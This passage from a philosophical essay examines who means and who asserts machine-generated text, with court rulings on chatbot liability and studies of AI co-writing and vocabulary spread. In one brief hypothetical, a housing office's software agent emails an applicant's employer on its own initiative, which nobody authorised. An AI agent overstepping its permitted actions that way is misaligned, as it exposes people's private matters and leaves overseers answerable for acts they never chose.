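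The rule determines whom Liz poked once we know whether the sentence describes a reaction or a comparison, but it doesn't determine which. Stone and Stojnić treat the sentence as ambiguous between two underlying structures. When a person says it, the process that produced it presumably settles which structure it has. The same may be true when a chatbot writes it, or the next sentence may help, for instance by reporting that Phil had deserved the poke. But if neither the chatbot's internal states nor the rest of the text favours one structure, nothing settles whom Liz poked.

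Stress raises a similar difficulty. Stone and Stojnić mention in a footnote that the sentence about Thatcher becomes acceptable if the speaker stresses "her". In speech, we can hear the stress. Ordinary writing doesn't show it, though a human author may have had it in mind. When a chatbot writes the sentence, there may be no fact about where the stress falls, even though the rule depends on one.

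The clerk's request to "bring the form on Friday" is also a problem, because nothing in the conversation makes one of the applicant's two forms more prominent than the other. Stone and Stojnić can consistently say that the clerk's intention settles what *he* meant but not what the sentence expressed.

So convention doesn't settle every case, but it leaves fairly little open. A text may contain a few sentences with no definite interpretation and still consist mostly of sentences that are true or false. The setting gives "Your application is complete" a definite interpretation. For text like this, an existing theory of meaning is enough if we drop the requirement that the writer intend something. Cappelen and Dever's more radical ideas are more useful for machines that sort the world into categories that people have never named.

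### Can the choice wait?

Leighton borrows a strategy from the philosopher of science Arthur Fine. Fine noticed that people who disagree about whether successful scientific theories reveal the ultimate nature of things still use the same results, and can keep doing so without settling the matter. For language, Leighton likewise recommends starting with what all the theories have in common and adding further requirements, such as Grice's intentions, only when we need them to answer a particular question.

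According to Leighton, the common core is the ability to respond suitably to what others say, repair misunderstandings, and correct mistakes. In one example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and a chatbot mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. The user explains that she meant Paris, Texas. The chatbot apologises and tells her about the town's Eiffel Tower, which has a cowboy hat on top. Leighton holds that the chatbot has taken part in a linguistic practice, whatever else it may lack.

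A chatbot cannot answer for what it says. Leighton distinguishes responding to norms, which means adjusting one's behaviour to fit them, from being responsible under them, which means recognising that they apply to oneself and treating one's statements as commitments. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney. The chatbot apologises and gives the right answer, but if the user starts a new conversation, it may say Sydney again. It has responded to the norm of correcting errors, but it has not committed itself to anything beyond that conversation.

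Leighton doesn't think newer features change this. Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and some can retrieve what they wrote weeks ago. But a program can retrieve an old statement without being under any pressure to reconcile it with a new one. Leighton concludes that the people who develop, deploy and use the system have to answer for what it produces.

The distinction is a good one, but inconsistency is weak evidence that chatbots lack responsibility. People also give opposite answers when somebody rephrases a question. And a woman with severe amnesia can take responsibility for what she said a minute ago, even though she can't defend what she said yesterday. Cappelen and Dever warn against this kind of inference from poor performance. Leighton also describes the gap both as a conceptual difference that better training won't overcome and as a finding about current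 systems that may not hold for all artificial ones, and these descriptions don't fit together well. The difference between the two abilities may well be conceptual, but we still have to examine a given system to find out whether it has both.

Intentionalists object, more basically, that the common core isn't shared. In the example about Paris, the user tells the chatbot what she *meant*. An intentionalist will say that repairing a misunderstanding consists in recognising what the other party intended, and that the chatbot only does something that looks similar. Leighton could say, more neutrally, that the chatbot's text changed suitably after the user objected. Everyone can accept that, but a satnav also changes its directions suitably after a driver misses a turning, and this hardly makes it a participant in a conversation.

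Leighton accuses intentionalists of excluding machines by definition, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for their requirement with examples like Sita's. Leighton's own proposal, that the three abilities are enough for taking part in language, would equally include machines by definition.

Leighton tries to stay neutral on whether a chatbot's statements really describe the world. Some theories require communicative intentions for this, and others require causal connections with the things described. For Leighton, it is enough that people are entitled to treat the statements as being about the world. People are entitled to do so if anyone can challenge the statements, evidence can overturn them, and people withdraw them when it does.

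Many practical decisions don't depend on which of these views is right. A traveller can check a chatbot's train times without a theory of meaning. But correcting mistakes was one of the three abilities in the common core, and a user who replaces "Sydney" with "Canberra" is correcting a mistake only if the chatbot's answer was about Australia and was false. She doesn't need to know why the answer meant what it did, so we can postpone choosing between theories that explain this. The core does assume that the answer meant something, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny.

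## Who says something when a machine drafts the message?

If the housing office's letter is false, an applicant who wants it corrected has to complain to somebody. The applicant could go to the clerk who released it, the office whose name is on it, or the company that built the software, but each could reply that the sentence was somebody else's. Explaining why the sentence is meaningful doesn't settle who asserted it, because a sentence can be meaningful without anyone asserting it, as in a grammar exercise.

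In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman separates three roles that the word "speaker" covers. The *animator* produces the sounds or marks. The *author* chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The *principal* is the party whose position the words state and who has to stand by them. Somebody complaining about a bad meal usually fills all three roles. Wee contrasts this with a company spokesperson, who speaks for the company rather than personally. The spokesperson animates a statement that the press office may have written, and the company is the principal.

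Software can take over some of these roles and leave others where they were:

| Message | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suggested reply, sent with a tap | The phone | The software supplies the words and the sender picks the sentiment | The sender |
| A letter drafted from a prompt | The office's mail system | Mostly the software, unless the clerk edits the draft | The office |
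| A company chatbot's answer | The chatbot | The chatbot, within limits the company sets | The company |
| An email an agent sends on its own initiative | The agent | The agent | Disputed |

In the easiest case, a friend texts "Dinner at seven?", the phone offers "Sounds good!" and "Can't make it", and the recipient taps the first. People have long sent words they didn't write. Somebody who buys a card reading "Thinking of you" means those words by sending it. Grice's analysis allows for this because it requires the sender to have an intention when sending the message, but doesn't require the sender to have composed it.

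The last case is the hardest. Suppose the housing office assigns a software agent to reduce its backlog. The agent finds that a payslip is missing and emails the applicant's employer: "Ms Osei has applied for council housing and we need proof of her income." The email comes from the office's address and uses "we". But nobody at the office decided to tell the employer anything, and the staff may be horrified when they find out.

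### Instrument or representative?

The simplest account treats the machine as an instrument and its user as the one who asserts something. The user must intend to convey something and have enough control over the machine to convey it. The account works for the tapped reply and for a letter that the clerk has read. It also works for the car park sign, whose owners have a general intention that covers every number it displays.

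It is less convincing for the chatbot. A company that installs one intends to give customers correct answers, so it doesn't intend to say the wrong ones. The chatbot also supplies the words, unlike a megaphone, which only makes somebody's words louder.

A second account treats the machine as a *proxy*, like an ambassador or an estate agent. What a proxy says within its authority counts as the principal's own statement, even if the principal never heard the words. In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), the philosopher Philip Nickel applied the idea to programs that generate text. On his view, such programs can author original messages, while law or convention assigns the responsibility to someone else. The proxy account requires a principal that can have commitments and some act that authorises the proxy to speak for it, but the principal need not have had the particular thought.

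If the office never authorised the agent to contact employers, then on the proxy account the agent's email doesn't count as the office telling the employer anything. But the employer had no way of knowing that the agent lacked authority. Lawyers deal with the human version of this problem through *apparent authority*, under which a firm that leads outsiders to believe that somebody may speak for it can be bound by what that person says. This sensible rule protects the employer, but it can also leave the office answerable for a statement it never decided to make.

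### How an office can have a position

Both accounts assume that an organisation can have a position for the words to state. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that such a position isn't always shorthand for what the organisation's staff think. They count a group as an agent if it has representations of how things are, motivations about how things should be, and the capacity to act on both. A problem about voting makes such a group more than the sum of its members.

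Suppose three officers have to decide whether an application is complete. To be complete, it needs a valid payslip, a valid identity document and valid proof of address.

| | Payslip valid? | Identity valid? | Address valid? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second officer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third officer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

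Each officer is consistent, but the majority accepts all three documents and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can always produce complete and consistent judgements on connected questions like these if it must accept any consistent set of individual opinions, give every member equal weight, and treat every question in the same way.

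To be consistent, the office must therefore give something up, such as a separate vote on whether the application is complete. It could vote only on the documents and draw the conclusion from the results. Its position would then be that the application is complete, even though all three officers think it isn't. A letter saying so would accurately state the office's position but no officer's opinion. Goffman's principal can therefore quite literally be an organisation, though its position still depends on what the officers think about the documents and on their agreement to follow the procedure.

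List and Pettit also set conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options on the evidence, and control which option it takes. A housing office with a complaints procedure and the power to withdraw letters meets these conditions well enough.

But a letter can also misstate the office's position. If the software mistakenly writes "complete" about a file that the office's procedure would have found incomplete, the office is like a company whose spokesperson has misread a statement. The words never expressed the office's position, but the office still has to correct them or stand by them.

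### Writing it together

In *Technology-Mediated Communication As Co-Production Between Humans and Machines*, the philosopher Marinus Ferreira (2020) argues that people and the programs they write with can form a single group agent, which is then responsible for the text. Ferreira takes the conditions for this from the philosopher Stephanie Collins. The group needs its own procedure that reliably produces consistent decisions, partly on moral grounds, about its goals and who does what. The roles must be filled by agents who each have some influence on the decisions, get enough information to follow them, and have committed to doing so. This commitment must be common knowledge among them.

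A team writing a press statement meets these conditions easily. Ferreira thinks it still meets them if its routine is to prompt a program and work from the draft. The example is a news story that GPT-2 produced in 2019 about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. In it, the unicorns had four horns. A person could change the text to one horn and feed it back, and the program would continue from there. Together, they can avoid a mistake that the program made alone. Current models seldom make such crude mistakes, and they now often catch the person's.

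Ferreira concludes that we should judge such a text once, as the work of the whole group, and not ask separately what each contributor was capable of. This is good advice for assessing the text, but as an account of who asserts it, it has trouble meeting Collins's condition about commitment. The program hasn't committed itself to following the group's decisions, and it shares no common knowledge with the clerk. For readers who hesitate to treat programs as members, Ferreira suggests counting the program among the group's material resources instead. But desks are material resources too, so on that version only the people make up the group agent, and "co-production" describes how the text was produced, not who asserts it.

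Ferreira also draws on the business ethicist Kirsten Martin, whose proposal helps divide the blame. Responsibility shifts towards users if they can see and correct an algorithm's errors, and otherwise stays with the developer. The clerk could have opened the file and noticed that the payslip was missing, which suggests that the clerk is responsible. But that check was hardly realistic with forty letters to release in a morning, and a manager had decided how long each letter should take.

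### Could the machine be the one asserting?

The remaining account treats the machine itself as an asserter. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two requirements for this in *AI Assertion* (2025). The machine's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and those who deal with the machine must be able to sanction it. The second requirement comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with rules. People who assert falsehoods lose credibility, and that risk is part of what makes an assertion worth relying on. Butlin and Viebahn think that a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Chatbots trained further for accuracy may meet it, but they fail the second.

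Users mark down chatbots' answers, and developers then retrain the chatbots. Whether this punishes a chatbot depends on whether it has something like an interest in being believed. If it doesn't, retraining it is like adjusting a thermometer that reads two degrees too high, which doesn't punish the thermometer. Cappelen and Dever, who credit chatbots with a full set of mental states, could say that a chatbot does have such an interest. Anyone less sure is left with the gap Leighton finds between responding to norms and answering for what one says.

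In June 2025, a man in China used a chatbot to look up a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, it replied that it was right. City News Service quotes the chatbot as writing, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan." It also advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, and he sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court held that an AI has no civil status and can't make binding expressions of intent by itself. It also held that the developer hadn't authorised the system to express intent on its behalf. The court thus rejected the AI as both a party to the promise and a proxy for the developer. The man had also failed to show that the false information affected his decisions. The lawyer Ivy Liang notes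 that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

The result seems right. A party that promises 100,000 yuan must be able to owe it, and the chatbot had no money and could not be in debt. That is a stronger reason to deny that it promised anything than any doubt about its understanding.

### The airline and the clinic

Companies have done worse when their chatbots misdescribed the companies' own business. The best-known ruling is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim from British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline said it didn't accept applications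 after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36, applied in time, and got nothing. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it. Customers had no reason to think that one part was more reliable than another. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

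The airline described the chatbot as a representative, while the tribunal described it as an instrument. The choice hardly mattered, since companies are usually responsible for their representatives too. The technology didn't matter either. The airline never explained how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT.

A German court had to consider the technology more closely in a case about a cosmetic clinic's chatbot. In April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot whether the clinic's two managing doctors, known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were and offered an appointment. Asked again, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and then in "aesthetic treatments". The doctors had no specialist qualification, and the last two specialist titles don't exist. None of these claims had ever appeared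 on the clinic's website.

The clinic argued that no human had decided what the chatbot answered. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in a judgment of May 2026 published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, accepted that one couldn't trace an individual answer to a human decision. But the clinic had decided to run the chatbot in that form. The court compared the chatbot to a program that assembles contracts from a customer's entries, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated as the provider's own conduct. It also noted that the clinic had stopped the false answers after the complaint with a new instruction and a keyword filter, so the clinic evidently had enough control.

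This is the instrument account again, with the same general intention that made it work for the car park sign. But the sign's owners wanted drivers to believe whatever number appeared, whereas the clinic would have denied what the answers said. The court held the clinic responsible for the answers even though the clinic's doctors knew they weren't specialists and the clinic had never claimed they were.

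Another German ruling, by the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), concerns the summaries that Google's AI Overviews feature places above search results. Two publishing companies complained about the summary shown for a search combining one company's name with a German word for "scam", which the search box had suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and described the supposed scams. It also linked the publishers to other, dubious firms, although none of the pages it cited made that connection.

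In Goffman's terms, Google claimed to be only an animator, displaying what other people had written. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it went beyond its sources and only Google could influence the algorithms that produced it. The court also rejected the defence that users could check the links, since the answer was complete on its own and carried no warning. The order is an interim injunction. Google said it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

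Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees these rulings as converging with one from Frankfurt, which accepted such liability in principle, and one from Hamburg. According to the OECD's summary, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), the Hamburg case concerned the chatbot Grok, which had falsely claimed that an association received government money. It is a little early to call this a convergence, because the Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

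DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable US decision by June 2026, although a 2025 California law already bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July a court denied Google's request to dismiss a case about false AI statements, which only allows the case to proceed.

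### What liability reveals about meaning

Liability for something doesn't make it meaningful. A shop is liable for a shelf that falls on a customer, though the shelf hasn't said anything. But besides identifying a harm and who was responsible for it, these judges had to decide what the clinic's chatbot had claimed before they could find the claim false.

The Munich court applied a rule of Germany's Constitutional Court, under which a statement has the sense that an unbiased and reasonable audience would give it, starting from the wording and taking account of the context that this audience could recognise. Neither the speaker's intention nor the injured party's understanding is decisive. German judges use the same rule for newspapers and politicians, so they didn't need a new one for machines. The rule is close to the view that competent hearers in general determine what an utterance means,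 and it is some evidence that such a standard can work without a speaker's intention.

The rule isn't strong evidence about what meaning consists in, because its purpose is to protect reputations. A headline damages a reputation through what readers take from it, whatever the editor intended. An intentionalist can accept the rule as a fair way to deal with that damage and still hold that the editor may have meant something else.

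Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that chatbots' outputs are meaningless, but they could still accept the award to Moffatt. The legal test covered statements that were "untrue, inaccurate, or misleading", and something without literal content can mislead people, as the handkerchief misleads the detective in Grice's example. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have more difficulty with the tribunal's finding that the chatbot and the web page were inconsistent, since a meaningless string can't be inconsistent with anything.

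The cases are better evidence that a message can have clear content without committing anyone to it. The promise of 100,000 yuan was as easy to understand as the airline's 90 days, and the Hangzhou court had to understand it to rule that it bound nobody. The courts also divided the principal's role. Security Management reports that the Munich court denied AI Overviews free speech protection on the ground that they are the product of an algorithm and not a person's opinion. Google therefore had to answer for the words as its own, without the protection that people get for expressing their own views.

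### Did the sender mean it before the draft?

People who write with a machine usually mean the result, but it is less clear when they began to mean it. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, describe a case in which the intention becomes definite only after the words appear. A scientist has a hunch too vague to put into words. The scientist asks a language model for help, and one of its suggested wordings "clicks". It feels like the right way to express the hunch, and it shapes how the scientist thinks about the idea afterwards. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this *retrospective stabilization*. On their account, the meaning doesn't belong to the model, but the scientist hasn't simply retrieved a finished thought either, because the exchange helped settle which of several possible thoughts the hunch became.

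They don't claim that all meaning arises this way, or that it requires a machine. A good editor can do the same for an author, or a friend who asks, "Do you mean that you felt guilty?"

All of this is compatible with speaker meaning as Grice defined it. If the scientist has the required intention when sending the sentence to colleagues, the scientist means it, however recent the intention. It is harder to say whether the click of recognition can be wrong. The client who picks a verse in cowrie divination has much the same experience, and there it was hard to say what would count as picking the wrong verse.

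The scientist is in a better position, because even a vague hunch rules some things out. Suppose the hunch is about why a plant grows towards a window, and the scientist already expects that covering the plant's tip will stop it from bending. If the wording that felt right implies that covering the tip makes no difference, the scientist has accepted something that doesn't fit the hunch. But if several wordings agree with everything the scientist expected, there was no earlier fact about which one the scientist meant. So part of the sender's meaning can exist before the draft, and the size of that part will vary from one message to the next.

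Sometimes a writer has nearly all of the meaning in mind before the machine suggests anything. In a 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues, 118 people in India and the United States wrote about topics such as their favourite food and public figures, some of them with AI suggestions. An Indian participant who began to type the name of the film star Shah Rukh Khan could be offered Shaquille O'Neal. That participant knew who they meant and could see that the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were harder to resist when they affected style, and Liapis and Panagopoulos note that they moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

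In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue and was set up to favour one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to write a post that agreed with it as people who wrote alone, and they were also more likely to report its opinion as their own in a survey afterwards. Most people who used the assistant didn't notice that it was biased.

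Each person got an assistant at random, so the difference between the groups can't have come from opinions they already held. Some of those who wrote that social media does good would have written the opposite with the other assistant. They may well have meant what they wrote by the time they submitted it. But if any of them felt that the assistant had put into words what they had thought all along, some of them were mistaken. People can fail to notice whether an assistant has expressed an opinion they already had or given them a new one.

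The effect doesn't seem to have been limited to GPT-3, which is long out of date. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues have since run two more experiments, in which 2,582 people wrote about contested social issues, and attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't remove the effect.

### What the recipient learns

The recipient sees only the finished message and has to guess who filled which role. Jess Hohenstein and colleagues studied this in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023). In their first experiment, 219 pairs of strangers discussed a policy question in a messaging app. Both, one or neither could use suggested replies. Where the suggestions were available, they made up about one in seven messages sent. People rated partners who actually used more suggestions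 as more cooperative and felt closer to them. But people who believed their partner was using suggestions rated that partner as less cooperative and more domineering.

The second finding is weaker than the first, because the researchers didn't control who became suspicious. Somebody who already disliked a partner's messages may have concluded that a machine wrote them. In a second experiment, with 299 pairs, the researchers varied the tone of the suggestions. Conversations with positive suggestions became more positive than those with negative suggestions or none. The software therefore influenced the sentiment as well as the wording, so the table seems to credit the sender with slightly too much of the authorship.

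If a machine drafts "Sounds good!" and the sender agrees with it, the literal content and the commitment to turn up for dinner are the same as if the sender had written it. If people still mind who wrote it, this is probably because they also learn something from the effort that a message took. Effort has natural meaning in Grice's sense, just as spots mean measles. Half an hour spent finding the right words for a condolence letter is a sign that the writer cares, whatever the letter says.

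Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman found a similar pattern in workplace messages in *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025). They asked 1,100 professionals to judge a congratulatory message from a supervisor, written with more or less help from AI. When AI had helped a little, 83 per cent considered the supervisor sincere, compared with between 40 and 52 per cent when it had helped a lot. The supervisor was imaginary, and people may be more forgiving of one they know.

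Such judgements depend on how much the machine did, which recipients often don't know. Liapis and Panagopoulos use the term *provenance laundering* for a person adopting a machine's wording as their own. Readers then trust the wording as much as they trust that person, who has sometimes forgotten where it came from. A supervisor who reads a machine's draft, agrees with every word and sends it has sincerely congratulated the employee. If the employee assumes from the well-chosen phrases that the supervisor spent an evening thinking about them, the employee has understood the message correctly but formed a false belief about how it was written.

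## What happens to shared meanings when machine wording returns to human use?

An employee who gets a machine-drafted message of congratulation may borrow a phrase from it to congratulate somebody else. The phrase can then pass from person to person without any of them knowing that a machine supplied it. Many people now draft with a few language models, and if they all borrow the same phrases, the shared pattern of use may change. If Burge is right about "arthritis", such a change can alter what individual speakers' words mean.

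Machine wording can affect such patterns through a process that Liapis and Panagopoulos call *recursive semantic normalization*. A language model generates wordings, and people select some of them and use them in letters, articles or conversations. Some of these uses persist, for example when an office saves a letter as a template or a speaker gets into the habit of using a phrase. The process is recursive because the wordings that persist become part of the language people meet next, and so influence what they write and accept in the following round.

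The account only requires people to treat a model's text as meaningful, whether or not it means anything by itself, so even Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept it. But Liapis and Panagopoulos use "semantic" broadly, applying it to a preference for certain words or stock phrases as well as to changes in the distinctions that people draw.

### A wording with a 20 per cent share

The following example and its numbers are invented, and are not taken from Liapis and Panagopoulos, who describe their model in words. Consider all the letters, templates and web pages that housing offices have in use. When these texts tell applicants that nothing is missing from their files, 20 per cent of them say "complete", and the others use a different wording, such as "ready for assessment". The offices adopt a language model that says "complete" 60 per cent of the time. Each year, text drafted with the model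 replaces a random 10 per cent of the stock, and the rest stays as it was. If x is the share of "complete" in one year, its share in the next year is:

x′ = 0.9x + 0.1(0.6)

After one year the share is 0.18 + 0.06, or 24 per cent, where the first term comes from the remaining old text and the second from the added machine-derived text. The share rises to about 36 per cent after five years and about 46 per cent after ten. The rise slows as the stock becomes more like the model's text, and the share never passes 60 per cent.

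To see what drives the change, let u be the portion of the stock that machine-derived text replaces each year, and m the share of "complete" in that text. Then x′ = (1 − u)x + um, so the share changes by u(m − x) each year. This is zero if u is zero or if m equals x. The example illustrates five propositions that Liapis and Panagopoulos put forward:

1. *Generating text isn't enough.* If the clerks delete every draft, u is zero and the share stays at 20 per cent, however many drafts the model writes. Drafts that leave no lasting trace have no effect either.
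2. *Maintaining a pattern differs from changing it.* If the model also says "complete" 20 per cent of the time, m equals x. The share then stays the same even as the model's text replaces most of the stock.
3. *Some people's choices count for more than others'.* A ministry that puts "complete" in a template for every office raises u far more than a clerk who uses it in one email. Developers have power of another kind, since nobody can take from a model a wording it never offers.
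4. *Shared software pushes everyone in the same direction.* A hundred offices with different habits may favour different wordings, whose effects partly cancel out. Offices that use the same model all move towards "complete".
5. *Small effects add up.* Nobody may notice a rise of four percentage points in a year, but after ten years the share has more than doubled.

The second proposition is easy to overlook because word counts would show no change. Yet the offices would have come to rely on the software to maintain their own habit. If the developer then released a version that tended to produce a different wording, the offices' language would change quickly because u would already be high. Only records of how each text was drafted would reveal this dependence in advance.

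Counting words can also make the software look more influential than it is. If "complete" would have reached 30 per cent in ten years anyway, the model accounts for only 16 points of the word's 26-point rise. Liapis and Panagopoulos therefore compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without machine text. Making this estimate is the hardest part of any real study, because nobody can observe that alternative.

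### If the model learns from the letters

The model in the example never changes. Suppose instead that its developers train a new version every year on the letters then in use. If each version copied the letters' share of "complete" exactly, m would always equal x, and the share would stay where it was. If each version used "complete" ten percentage points more often than the letters it learned from, the share would rise by one point a year and wouldn't stop at 60 per cent.

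Models trained on the output of earlier models can also deteriorate, which researchers call *model collapse*. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that the rare parts of the original data disappear, and later models no longer reflect what that data was like. For instance, if a wording appears in one letter in ten thousand, a model may write five thousand letters without using it. A successor that learns only from those letters can't learn it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a simple mathematical case in which one repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve. The curve gets narrower until all the samples are the same.

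Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, drew attention to the collapse that can follow when developers train models indiscriminately on machine-made data. The severity of the danger depends on what else is in the training data. Seddik and colleagues show that collapse is unavoidable if models learn only from machine-made data, but can be avoided if the proportion of such data stays below a limit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found no collapse when machine-made data accumulated alongside the original data instead of replacing it. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a later result in which models collapse even with mixed data, and suggests that each round of training may need fresh human material.

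Researchers measure model collapse by the quality and variety of a model's output. Recursive semantic normalization is a change in a community's language, and not necessarily for the worse. It can occur with a single model that is never retrained, because people carry the wording from one round to the next. A model could also collapse in a laboratory without anyone outside reading its output. The two processes are connected when developers collect new training data, because the wording people have kept determines what there is to collect.

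### The hybrid semantic system

Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that studying only individual speakers or only the model can't explain such changes. They propose studying the *hybrid semantic system*, a field of practice in which people, text-generating machines and institutions together shape which wordings become available and stable. For the housing letters, this system would include the clerks, the model and its developers, the ministry that issues templates, and the applicants who repeat a letter's wording when they phone the office.

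They distinguish two kinds of hybridity. *Weak hybridity* means that language models come from human language. This is true but doesn't explain much, since dictionaries come from human language too. *Strong hybridity* is the more interesting claim. It arises when people and institutions regularly reuse what the models produce, so that this output helps shape the language from then on, to a greater or lesser degree.

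Esposito asks whether an algorithm can be a partner in communication, whereas Liapis and Panagopoulos are concerned with what happens to its wording afterwards. They don't credit the model with thoughts or with authority over correct usage. People still decide whether to accept, edit or reject what it offers. But the model's developers have influenced which options people see, and people's sense of what sounds right may come partly from machine text they read earlier.

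Printers, dictionary-makers and schools have standardised language for centuries. Liapis and Panagopoulos acknowledge this, but say that language models are new in combining two things. They compose new sentences while people are still looking for words, and a handful of models do this for a large part of the population. There may also be nobody to ask why a model uses a certain word so often, whereas a writer who dislikes a dictionary's ruling can find out who made it.

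### When does a habit become a norm?

A wording can be common without being correct. A semantic norm is a pattern of use that people treat as correct, so that departures count as mistakes. Liapis and Panagopoulos suggest three signs that a pattern from machine text has become a norm:

- *Correction.* People treat departures from the pattern as errors and change them.
- *Expectation.* People expect one another to follow the pattern, and notice when somebody doesn't.
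- *Codification.* The pattern enters templates, style guides or marking schemes.

In one hypothetical example, teachers adopt phrases that a model wrote to describe good work. The phrases end up in the marking scheme, and students whose essays depart from them lose marks, even if nobody knows that a machine wrote the phrases.

Correction is the most important of the three signs, because a style guide may go unread and people can expect a pattern without thinking it right. But none of the three shows that a norm concerns meaning rather than style. A manager who changes "ready for assessment" to "complete" in every letter is enforcing a house style. Correction helps to fix what "complete" applies to only when it concerns the word's meaning, as when a manager says "You can't call that file complete, nobody has checked the payslip".

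Liapis and Panagopoulos also count automatic checks as correction. But a program that blocked every letter without the word "complete", like the filter that led people to write "unalive", would spread one wording without making other wordings incorrect.

### Counting words in millions of texts

The best evidence that machine wording is returning to human use comes from published writing. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method epidemiologists use to estimate deaths in a pandemic. Using 15.1 million English abstracts of biomedical papers published from 2010 to 2024, they extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the proportion of abstracts that would contain it in 2024, then compared this with the actual proportion. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted.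 The proportion of abstracts containing "potential", already a common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted.

Vocabulary also changes when the subject matter does. In 2021, words such as "pandemic" appeared far more often than predicted. Nearly all the excess words of that period were about the subject of the research, whereas nearly all those of 2024 were matters of style. A change in subject matter does not explain the sudden rise of words such as "underscores" and "showcasing". Two thirds of the 379 excess style words in 2024 were verbs.

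Kobak and colleagues estimated how many abstracts a language model had processed by counting those with at least one word from a chosen group. Ten common words gave an excess of 13.4 per cent, and 291 rarer words gave 13.6 per cent. They concluded that a model had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts published in 2024. The estimates were about 5 per cent for Britain and Australia and about 20 per cent for China and South Korea, though native English speakers may simply be better at deleting the words that models overuse.

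The phrase "at least" needs some care, because an author who picks up "delve" from other people's papers and never uses a model also adds to the excess. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate such borrowing from direct use, though they suspect that borrowing is much rarer. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which applies the method to Korean, therefore calls the result a "conditional lower bound". This limitation is unfortunate for anyone interested in shared language, because they want to measure the borrowing itself.

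Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used a different method on reviews of papers submitted to AI conferences. They collected reviews written before ChatGPT, had a model write others, and estimated which mixture of the two best matched the adjectives in new reviews. If an adjective appeared in 1 per cent of human sentences, 11 per cent of machine sentences and 2 per cent of new ones, for example, the new sentences would fit a mixture with one machine sentence in ten. In tests on known mixtures, the method's estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points.

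The estimated share of peer-review text substantially modified by a machine ranged from 6.5 per cent at one conference to 16.9 per cent at another. At a third, it rose from 1.6 per cent before ChatGPT to 10.6 per cent after. Reviews for 15 journals in the Nature group showed no significant rise. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, as one would expect if people short of time rely more on a model. It was also higher in reviews that most resembled the other reviews of the same paper. This doesn't prove that using a model made them alike, since reviewers with little to say might both use a model and make the obvious points.

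*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 from the United Nations. It estimated that by late 2024 language models had helped write up to 24 per cent of the corporate text and nearly 14 per cent of the UN text. For complaints to a US consumer agency, it put the share at about 18 per cent, and slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees. Models may help people who find official language difficult to use it, but also make their complaints sound like everyone else's.

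Growth had slowed by 2024, but Liang and colleagues point out that text from newer models may be harder to detect, so the estimates are a poor guide to current levels. The estimates do show that organisations publish machine wording on a large scale, so u is well above zero in some fields. But they measure the machine's share of new text, not of all text in circulation.

### "Delve" in conversation

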